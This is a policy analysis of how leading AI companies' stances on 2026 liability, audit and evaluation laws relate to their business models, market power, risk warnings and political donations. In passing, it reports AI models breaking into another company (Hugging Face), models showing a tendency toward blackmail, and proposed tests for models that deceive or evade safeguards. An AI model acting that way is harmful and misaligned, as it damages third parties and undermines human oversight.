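### Do companies with more consumers want more protection from lawsuits?

A company whose chatbot reaches the general public should care more about liability than one that sells mainly to businesses. There do not seem to be comparable public figures on each company's share of consumer users or on injury lawsuits by product, so the table describes each company's customers only roughly.

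| Company | Main customers for its AI | Position on liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | General public and businesses | Backed a shield for catastrophic harm, April 2026, then disowned it; backed safety duties for children's chatbots, August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Largely businesses | Opposed that shield and backed liability for harm to children, April 2026 |
| Meta | Users of its social apps | Opposed responsibility for other people's use of its models, 2024; on chatbot injuries, none found |
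| xAI | General public | Sued over Minnesota's penalties for "nudification" tools, July 2026 |
| Microsoft | Largely businesses | Praised a bill that would spare image services making good-faith efforts to prevent abuse, 2024 |
| Google | General public and businesses | None found |

xAI and Anthropic are roughly where the explanation puts them. A company with an image generator for the public fought a law that would penalise such generators, and a company with fewer consumers accepted liability for injuries to children. Microsoft has less consumer exposure but still praised an exemption.

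OpenAI's positions are harder to explain by its business model. The Illinois liability shield it supported would not have covered the wrongful-death suits it already faced over ChatGPT. Anthropic opposed the shield even though it had as much reason as OpenAI to want protection from a catastrophic claim, since its models are at least as good at finding security flaws. OpenAI's exposure was greater on children's chatbots, yet it accepted new duties there.

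Companies also have a business reason to accept rules, because a company that meets a detailed legal standard can point to it when a family sues. But if consumer exposure can explain both why a company resists a rule and why it welcomes one, it doesn't help much in predicting which position the company will take.

The two companies also disagreed about enforcement. Axios reported in July that Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill that would let the state attorney general sue companies and seek civil penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a milder bill without that power. Those suits would be over a company's failure to follow the law, not injuries to its users, so OpenAI's larger consumer business does not explain the disagreement.

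### What the explanation still covers

The business-model explanation fails most clearly for OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell similar products in similar ways but took opposite sides on the Illinois shield, the Massachusetts evaluations and the open-weights letter. In June, Altman told a Senate committee that developers should not need government approval before releasing a model. That month, Amodei proposed letting regulators block unsafe models. Differences in their customers might explain part of this, but not their opposite views on who should judge a frontier model.

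The business-model explanation is also hard to disprove. Google sells closed models, cloud computing and advertising, so someone can match almost any position it takes to one of those businesses afterwards. A fair test would require naming the relevant business before Google announced its position.

Business models best explain the positions of companies that make money from AI without relying on a closed frontier model of their own, such as Nvidia and Replit. Among frontier developers, they better predict which clause a company will oppose than whether it will endorse a law. Meta objected to being held responsible for modified models, and xAI objected to describing its training data. If a new bill required every developer to be able to recall its models, Meta would very likely oppose that clause, whatever its position on the rest of the bill.

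## Do leading companies support rules that burden their rivals?

OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products in similar ways, so critics who doubt their support for regulation usually point to their size instead. They say the two companies want safety rules as a moat, a lasting barrier that keeps competitors out. The wording of the laws and the companies' changing fortunes are two ways to test this version of the market-position explanation.

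### How a safety rule could protect the largest firms

Much of the cost of obeying a safety law is fixed. A small developer needs a safety framework, a way to report incidents and people to run both, just as a large one does. The table shows what this means for two companies that each pay $20 million a year to comply. That bill is invented for illustration, and so is the newcomer's revenue. The large firm's revenue is the annual pace that Anthropic had reportedly reached by August 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

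| | Large firm | Newcomer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual revenue | $65 billion | $600 million |
| Compliance bill | $20 million | $20 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.03% | 3.3% |

If the law made no exception for small firms, a company with revenue of $200 million would spend 10% of that revenue on compliance. That share is more than 100 times what its larger rival would spend to cover the same cost. OpenAI used this argument against state rules in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

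Delays could hurt newcomers more than paperwork would. If every new model needed government approval and the wait was three months, an established developer could keep selling its previous model, but a startup awaiting approval for its only product would have to pay salaries and computing bills with nothing to sell. Few organisations can properly evaluate a frontier model, and those that can might serve their biggest customers first.

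American airlines are the classic precedent for companies using regulation to keep out rivals. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, describes how they took control of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that regulated them. In 40 years, the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). No state frontier AI law gives officials the board's power to keep a company out of the market, so the comparison fits a future licensing system better than it fits SB 53.

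### Who makes the accusation

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Get the White House Off Its Back*, Amodei replied in a blog post that Anthropic proposed an alternative whenever it disagreed with a policy, and that it shared the administration's goal of keeping America ahead in AI.

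Sacks overstated Anthropic's part in state lawmaking. In July 2024, the company refused to support SB 1047 as it then stood. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53. Anthropic endorsed that bill only in the week it passed.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. Amodei responded on X that the company designed its proposals to hold back the leading developers and help their smaller rivals. He said many of the rules it favoured exempted companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or applied only to the most capable models. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. Sacks then wrote that a federal regulator would handicap the United States against China and would be "a DMV for AI",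 a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

Kahn sided with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although big chains probably find the food safety rules easier to follow. The example shows that a rule can favour large firms and still be worth having. It is a poor guide to how many frontier developers could survive, though, because opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars.

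OpenAI faced the same accusation that month, after it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, technology and review committees would push costs onto smaller developers and could create a "moat", though he added that the protections might still be needed. His argument depends on the new duties eventually applying to companies that SB 53 now exempts. Some of the costs would also be lower for smaller developers. OpenAI said its new safeguards required "meaningful compute" as well as engineering work, and a company with smaller training runs should need less compute.

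The suspicion extends beyond Sacks's side of politics. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

By July 2026 the heads of those two companies and Google DeepMind had all published plans for outside scrutiny of frontier models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body like FINRA, the self-regulator that American brokerage firms fund and the federal government supervises. Anthropic's Jack Clark praised Hassabis's plan and wrote that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" on outside testing.

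That agreement might not reassure a startup. Axios noted that the three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Hassabis's plan deserves the most suspicion on this point, because established companies would fund a body that might eventually control who could sell frontier models.

### Whom the rules cover

Readers can check Amodei's reply against the laws. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers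 mainly have to report serious incidents and publish a few basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses.

Revenue from any line of business counts, so Google and Meta would qualify on their advertising revenue alone. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so it can't avoid qualifying on the basis of its own sales.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings also says that no existing model reaches the law's computing threshold, so its estimate is best read as a list of companies that are rich enough and close enough to the threshold. The law firm Crowell & Moring disagrees about existing models, and its *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful that reach the threshold.

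Legislators added the revenue test while the bill was in the Assembly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first set the threshold at $100 million to protect smaller startups, and legislators later raised it in response to the bill's opponents. Anthropic had suggested a similar figure, as the table shows. The first row comes from its 2025 proposal for a federal law, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, and the last from its June 2026 framework.

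| Rule or proposal | Computing threshold | Company size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | Not fixed | About $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending |
| SB 53, earlier version | 10^26 operations | $100 million in revenue |
| SB 53, as signed | 10^26 operations | $500 million in revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | $500 million in revenue |
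| Anthropic's 2026 framework | 10^25 operations | $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion a year in AI research and development |

A company trying to burden its smaller rivals would want the revenue threshold to be as low as possible. Anthropic had suggested $100 million, but it endorsed SB 53 with a threshold of $500 million and then used the higher figure in its own framework. This is modest evidence in the company's favour, because the $100 million was only an example and legislators had settled on $500 million by 2026.

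The spending test can cover newcomers sooner than a revenue test. WIRED named three companies that might soon meet the thresholds: Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral. Each has raised billions of dollars, but their revenue is far below Anthropic's. State laws would exempt them from most duties until their sales grew. Anthropic's framework would cover them as soon as they spent $1 billion a year on research and trained a large enough model, even if they had sold nothing.

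Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million. This was a weak answer, because Anthropic was itself a young company and its annualised revenue a month later was 130 times the threshold. WIRED offered a better defence, that any company able to build a powerful model creates the same danger. The hypothetical $20 million cost would also be unwelcome but unlikely to keep a company out of the market, since it would be at most 2% of the research budget of one that qualified through its spending.

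Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, the computing threshold in SB 53, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Commenters on backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, thought Anthropic's largest models had probably used more. If so, SB 53 would still treat Anthropic as a frontier developer, but the law's main duties would apply only to those models.

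When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that the bill's threshold might miss powerful models, and its 2026 framework proposed one ten times lower. This weakens the cynical reading that Anthropic backed the threshold because its rivals' models crossed it and most of its own did not. The threshold also helps newcomers, since a startup that trains a strong model with too little computing power to reach it has no duties as a frontier developer under SB 53.

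The laws will cover more models as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. One company can train many models, so the number of companies should rise more slowly. Still, the revenue test will matter more for startups in 2028 than it did when Newsom signed SB 53.

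### What compliance costs

No published estimate appears to exist of what SB 53 or the Illinois law costs a developer. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 made official the practices that responsible labs "already voluntarily follow", which implies that its own extra cost was small. SB 53 also lets a company meet the reporting duty for a new model through a system card, the safety document that Anthropic and others already publish with their models. A newcomer that crossed the revenue threshold would have to build more of these practices and documents from scratch, which gives some support to the argument that such rules protect leading companies from rivals.

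Companies that qualify later get less time to prepare for the Illinois audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. OpenAI and Anthropic got almost 18 months' notice. A company that first qualified in 2029 would get 90 days, although it could see its revenue approaching the limit well before then.

### Did support for rules grow with market power?

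If companies back rules to keep rivals out, their support should rise as they pull ahead. In 2024 Anthropic was a challenger to OpenAI and Google. By August 2026 it was earning revenue at more than seven times its late-2025 rate, and investors had valued it at $965 billion. The table shows the predictions of a simple moat theory, in which the biggest firms back costly rules and the smaller ones resist them.

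| Company and period | Market position | Moat theory predicts | What the company did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Challenger | Opposition | Thought SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs once legislators had amended it |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Among the leaders | Support | Backed outside evaluation in Massachusetts, then circulated a weaker federal draft |
| OpenAI, 2024–2025 | Leader | Support | Opposed SB 1047 and sought an easier way to comply with state rules |
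| OpenAI, 2026 | Among the leaders | Support | Backed audits in Illinois and opposed outside evaluation in Massachusetts |
| Google, 2024–2026 | Very rich, with frontier models | Support | Opposed SB 1047 and the Massachusetts evaluations |
| Meta, 2024–2026 | Very rich, usually behind on models | Support | Opposed SB 1047 and refused the EU code |

The theory fits poorly with OpenAI's position before 2026 and with Google's and Meta's throughout. The $20 million annual cost would be about 0.01% of Meta's revenue at its early 2026 level, so under the theory Meta should have been among the strongest supporters. Arguing that Meta needed freedom from rules more than protection from rivals, because its models were behind, would make the prediction depend on a company's lead in models rather than its wealth, but OpenAI had that lead when it opposed SB 1047.

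Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. Its demands grew with its revenue, as the theory predicts, but its models also became much more dangerous over the same period, and Amodei gave that as his reason. Its 2024 position on SB 1047 helps separate the two explanations. The bill had no revenue test, so its audits would have burdened Anthropic more than OpenAI or Google, but Amodei still slightly favoured it.

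Anthropic's federal draft of October 2026 also counts against the theory that leading companies support rules to burden their rivals, though for a less flattering reason. Its checks were so weak that complying would have cost every developer little.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which would save them new spending and force competitors to meet the same standard. This narrower version of the theory is consistent with Anthropic's support for SB 53 and OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits. It does not explain Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations, which would have required it to undergo new checks up to three times a year.

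### Why capture usually weakens rules

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Many people who talk about capture think only of strict rules, but this definition also covers a company getting a necessary rule deleted. It excludes lobbying for a good rule, even if the company profits from it.

The study was based on 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two of the interviewees had worked in Congress, five were researchers, and the other ten came from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The interviewers asked what AI companies wanted from policy and how they tried to get it, and two members of the study team then classified the answers independently.

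Most interviewees did not believe that regulatory capture had already happened in the United States, so their fear of weak rules was mostly about the future. Only three discussed the use of policy to affect competition. One said companies were not yet seeking moats because they had not yet turned their models into successful products. That reason no longer applies to a company with Anthropic's revenue, so the study's low count of such concerns may be out of date.

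In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. Agenda-setting is shaping which problems and solutions officials consider, for example by warning that regulation would mean losing a race with China or by offering voluntary commitments as the model for a law. Experts named direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in ten, and control over information, such as withholding details about training data, in nine.

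The sample was small and not random, and the researchers asked only about harmful influence. The results show what informed outsiders feared in early 2024, before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. They can't show how often capture occurs.

Still, companies will probably push more for weak rules than for strict ones. Every developer gains when a legislature drops a duty, so rivals can lobby for that together through the same trade groups. A rule that shuts out competitors helps only the firms it protects, and they have to defeat everyone else to get it. Companies also know far more about their models than legislators do, which makes it easier to argue that a proposed test is unworkable. And a strong regulator can act against the company that asked for it, as happened in June 2026 when the government made Anthropic withdraw two models.

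Leading firms may also have little need for laws that keep rivals out, since the hypothetical $20 million compliance bill would add only 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

Small firms also lobby for weaker rules. Two interviewees told Wei and colleagues that Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Mistral is one of the newcomers that strict rules would supposedly keep out of the market, and it sought an exemption rather than stricter rules for others.

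Under this pressure from opponents of SB 53, legislators dropped the audits, cut the penalties, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Under the final text, a company that loses control of a frontier model must report it as that kind of incident only if somebody is killed or injured. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it fell outside California's disclosure rules.

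## Do companies that warn most about AI risk accept the strictest rules?

If companies back rules because their leaders fear the technology, the companies whose leaders describe the worst dangers should accept the strictest laws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta roughly fitted that pattern before 2026. Since then the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have begun to describe much the same dangers as Amodei, but their companies still oppose bills that Anthropic supports.

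### What the leaders say

Amodei has paired his warnings with calls for legislation more consistently than the others. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted by Lockwood, he wrote that competition would make it harder for companies to work on the risk of AI systems acting on their own, and that "the only solution is legislation". In June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

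Altman's warnings have been less steady. In 2023 he told senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and welcomed regulation. At a Senate hearing in May 2025 he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Tech Policy Press called the hearing a notable shift in posture. In February 2026 he said AI urgently needed safeguards and the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that July, he said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

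The change in politics between 2023 and 2025 explains why Altman turned against approvals better than fear of AI does, since models became much more capable in those years and growing fear would have been a reason to keep supporting approvals. By 2025 Republicans ran the Senate, and Ted Cruz, who chaired that year's hearing, attacked European-style rules at it. Amodei faced the same Congress a month later, when he publicly opposed the moratorium on state AI laws.

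Hassabis wrote in July 2026 that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain was probably "only a few short years away". He argued that progress was outpacing scientists' understanding and that biological and nuclear threats might soon emerge. Musk's warnings go back to 2014. Zuckerberg, the exception, complained on 28 July 2026 that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values".

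### What Altman and Hassabis proposed in July 2026

Altman called for "a US-led international forum" in the Financial Times on 1 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum, which would include government representatives and independent experts, would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules. It would enforce its rules mainly by controlling access to frontier models and markets, which would put little pressure on a country with good models of its own.

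On 14 July, Hassabis published a more detailed plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposed an American standards body, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry, whose board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would decide which models counted as frontier models by their scores on a changing set of benchmarks. A strong model trained with little computing power would therefore be covered, but could fall below SB 53's computing threshold.

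At first, labs would voluntarily share each model up to 30 days before release. The body would test the model's abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and check whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The labs would help write the early tests, but the body would eventually keep its own tests secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

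Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running within "months", ideally before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Axios reported that Altman and Musk both praised the plan. Even David Sacks thought it had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation, according to Fortune (2026), which also cited a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a similar body. But praising the plan required very little of the other companies, because its compulsory stage would come later and had no set date.

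### Where the warnings and the positions diverge

The table lists each leader's recent view and the strictest specific frontier rule that the leader or company has backed. It leaves out the companies' own proposals.

| Leader | View of the danger in 2026 | Strictest specific rule backed | Rules opposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Only legislation can address the risk | Massachusetts evaluations, 2026 | SB 1047 before its amendments, 2024 |
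| Altman (OpenAI) | AI may need to be developed more slowly | Audits in the federal FRONTIER Act, September 2026 | SB 1047; Massachusetts evaluations |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Progress is outpacing understanding | None found | SB 1047; Massachusetts evaluations |
| Musk (xAI) | Praised Hassabis's plan | SB 1047, 2024 | No frontier rule found; xAI sued over three other state AI laws |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Rivals exaggerate the danger | None before it became law | SB 1047 |

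Google has the widest gap between what its leaders propose and what the company supports. Hassabis wants outsiders to test frontier models, but Google opposed a Massachusetts bill that would have required this. Its stated reason was that no standards for such tests exist yet. Hassabis's plan would develop standards before making the tests compulsory, so the two positions can be reconciled.

But Google has resisted binding tests before. In 2024 it objected to the evaluations that SB 1047 would have required before a model's release, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also records that DeepMind lobbied European officials in 2022 and 2023 not to classify general-purpose models as "high-risk", which would have brought stricter duties. A company that shared Hassabis's urgency might have asked Massachusetts to delay the evaluations until standards were ready. Google did not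 back them in any form, perhaps partly because Hassabis runs only a division, while the parent company also has cloud and advertising businesses to protect.

OpenAI's warnings about AI risk don't match its position on who can stop a release. On 3 June 2026, four weeks before Altman's op-ed, the company said he would lobby against requiring government approval for new models and ask Congress for more money for federal testing (Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026)). Fast Company Middle East reported that he made this argument to a Senate committee that month, but Reuters described only a company statement and meetings with members of Congress. He testified on this point in 2025.

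The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* noted that OpenAI had long accepted evaluation and disclosure while resisting requirements for government approval before release. If federal scientists found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, testing rules would let them warn the company and perhaps the public, while approval rules would also let them keep the model off the market. Reuters pointed out that federal requirements could hurt profits by slowing releases, and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares.

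A similar gap existed in 2023. The Future of Life Institute records that while Altman was asking for an international AI agency, OpenAI was lobbying European officials to exempt models like GPT-4 from strict requirements unless someone adapted them for specific uses.

OpenAI's position changed considerably in September 2026. On the 9th, Lehane wrote that the company now supported some bills it had declined to endorse, because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. On the 14th, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a law before working on safer development. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. On the 15th, Lehane backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. This was the company's first support for a federal audit mandate,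 according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Lehane supported parts of the bill, but it is unclear whether those included the Commerce Department's power to suspend a model. Even so, a month later Anthropic was showing Congress its draft with self-certified evaluators. Anthropic had warned about AI risk the longest, but it was asking for the weaker rule on federal audits.

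When the White House raised a security vulnerability in Anthropic's own products in the summer, the company disputed how serious it was, and the export controls followed, Axios reported. Anthropic may have been right. But a developer that wants regulators to be able to block dangerous models will sometimes disagree with them about which models are dangerous, and the October draft would have let it argue its case before a judge first.

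Zuckerberg's words and Meta's lobbying are consistent, since he plays down the danger of AI and Meta opposes most frontier rules. This doesn't prove that he is more sincere than the others, because a company that wants to release open-weight models has a commercial reason to play down the danger.

### What employees have asked for

Employees' views are a useful second measure, because staff do not write their company's lobbying letters. Axios reported in September 2024 that more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. They argued that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks and that it was reasonable to expect companies to test for them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so some signers were publicly disagreeing with their current or former employers.

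The letter can't show how many colleagues agreed with it, because employees who say nothing may agree with their company or be afraid of it. Three months earlier, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had complained that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing concerns, and six of them stayed anonymous, The Hill reported.

A much larger group signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow AI development deliberately. They worried that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control.

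The AI workers did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought their wording played down the danger because a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean either today's security incidents or human extinction.

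In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The staff shares below come from a tally made that evening, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Employer | Signers on the first day | Approximate share of staff | Company's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Endorsed the petition |
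| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Endorsed the petition |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | None found |
| Meta | 62 | No figure | None found |

The shares are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. Google's share is probably too high, since its signers include people from Google Cloud, while its staff total appears to cover only DeepMind. Senior people were more likely to sign than junior ones. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was the only conspicuous absence.

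Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the petition on the day Zuckerberg was complaining about doom. This is the clearest gap between a company's leader and its senior staff. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such gap, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. Employees of either company could sign without contradicting their boss, so the petition is a less independent measure of staff views there than the 2024 letter was.

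Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, dismissed the petition, writing, "They could just stop." The signers answered that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals. Each company might prefer that everyone slowed down, yet each does best by racing ahead, whatever the others do. A company in that position can sincerely want a law while continuing to build. But the same reasoning should make it welcome a law that also binds its rivals, including a state law that applies to every large developer, so OpenAI and Google would have little reason to oppose the Massachusetts evaluations, except that Chinese labs might escape them.

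### Does the belief come first?

A company's interests can also shape what its leaders and staff believe. Researchers who worry about catastrophe may prefer to work at Anthropic, and a company that markets itself as cautious may promote people who speak convincingly about caution. The high share of signers at Anthropic fits this account, but it fits sincere concern just as well. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether AI companies hire or promote people for their views on risk.

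Warnings about AI can help a company recruit people, whether or not its leaders believe them. Fortune (2026) discussed a long investigation of Altman by the reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, and the question of whether his concern about safety was a pose, first to win funding from Musk and later to attract and keep talented researchers. If so, OpenAI's warnings would be better evidence of its need for staff than of the risks.

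Warnings can also advertise a product. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would call the frightening scenarios in Anthropic's June framework a marketing ploy. The suspicion is reasonable. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades, which a customer could read as a warning or as a sales pitch.

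Some disclosures, however, give businesses little reason to buy a company's products. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic had deliberately publicised its models' tendency to engage in blackmail, and OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company. Mythos also brought the government into Anthropic's release decisions, which probably cost the company sales in June.

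Talking about a slowdown has also brought legal risk. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate their pace, and that on the 12th the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours. Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements. The leaders may not have expected to be sued, but Amodei's request for a waiver shows he knew that coordination could be illegal.

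### What a shared belief leaves open

The idea that companies' views of AI risk shape their positions on laws best fits the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI before 2026. They sold similar products, and Anthropic, as the smaller company, was less able to afford new rules. Yet Anthropic tentatively favoured the amended SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. Fast Company Middle East reported that in 2025 Anthropic opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, while OpenAI supported it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google and Meta also wanted federal law to override state rules that year. Amodei's greater alarm about AI explains the differences between Anthropic and OpenAI better than either company's products or market share.

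It explains much less about 2026, because leaders who agree about the danger can still disagree about who should control it. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the start, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body that would begin with voluntary reviews, and Altman wanted an international forum. People might sincerely prefer oversight by federal scientists who can see classified information if they worry mainly about biological weapons, or want Massachusetts to act first if they expect Congress to do nothing for years.

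What a company accepts while Congress fails to act can help show whether it sincerely prefers federal rules or is calling for them as a delaying tactic. OpenAI has begun to accept state rules as a stopgap. Lehane wrote in September that he would prefer a national requirement for independent technical assessments, but he endorsed SB 813, which lets California designate organisations to carry them out. He also said that OpenAI supported the independent audits in the Massachusetts bill, but not the bill's model evaluations. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that month that OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill. Google does not appear to have endorsed any state frontier rule as a stopgap, even though Hassabis wanted his standards body running by the end of the year.

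## Do spending and private lobbying match the public positions?

A large political donation is better evidence of what a company wants than a public endorsement, because an endorsement takes only a press release, while few donors spend $20 million on a cause they want to lose. Private requests can be just as revealing, because they earn the company no public goodwill. If a company praises a bill in public but privately asks a committee to delete its main clause, the private request is the better guide to what it wants.

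Both kinds of evidence are still ambiguous. A donation to a political group pays for everything the group does, including things the donor dislikes, and some donors mainly want access to politicians. A private request may be an opening offer in a negotiation, or a guess about what Congress will pass. Anthropic used the second explanation to defend the weak federal bill it showed lawmakers in 2026. Outsiders learn only about the requests that leak, so a company can look consistent just because its requests haven't leaked.

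### Anthropic's donations

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that former members of Congress Chris Stewart and Brad Carson had founded to promote AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) said the group would work for transparency rules, export controls on AI chips, and regulation aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group would also oppose preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. The company argued that these policies did not serve its own interests, since they would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". The transparency rules would do that, but the chip controls would burden Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

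The February announcement did not mention that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Many news outlets had assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertising, and neither Anthropic nor the group corrected them. A spokesperson disclosed the condition only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer thought the ambiguity had probably helped Public First Action, which looked like a well-funded counterweight to its opponents without having the money to spend on candidates.

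Anthropic was clearer when it gave another $20 million on 21 July, stating in its announcement that neither donation could be used to influence any federal, state or local election (Anthropic, 2026).

The condition constrains the group less than it seems to. A nonprofit of this type can spend money on elections as long as that is not its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend almost as much of other donors' money on candidates. By the end of June it claimed to have raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and at most a quarter of that came from Anthropic.

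Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money in May to Public First, a super PAC in the same network. Unlike his company's gifts, that money can fund campaigns for or against candidates (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026).

### Greg Brockman's money and OpenAI's

The largest network on the other side is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. They gave the same amounts to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI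 Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*.

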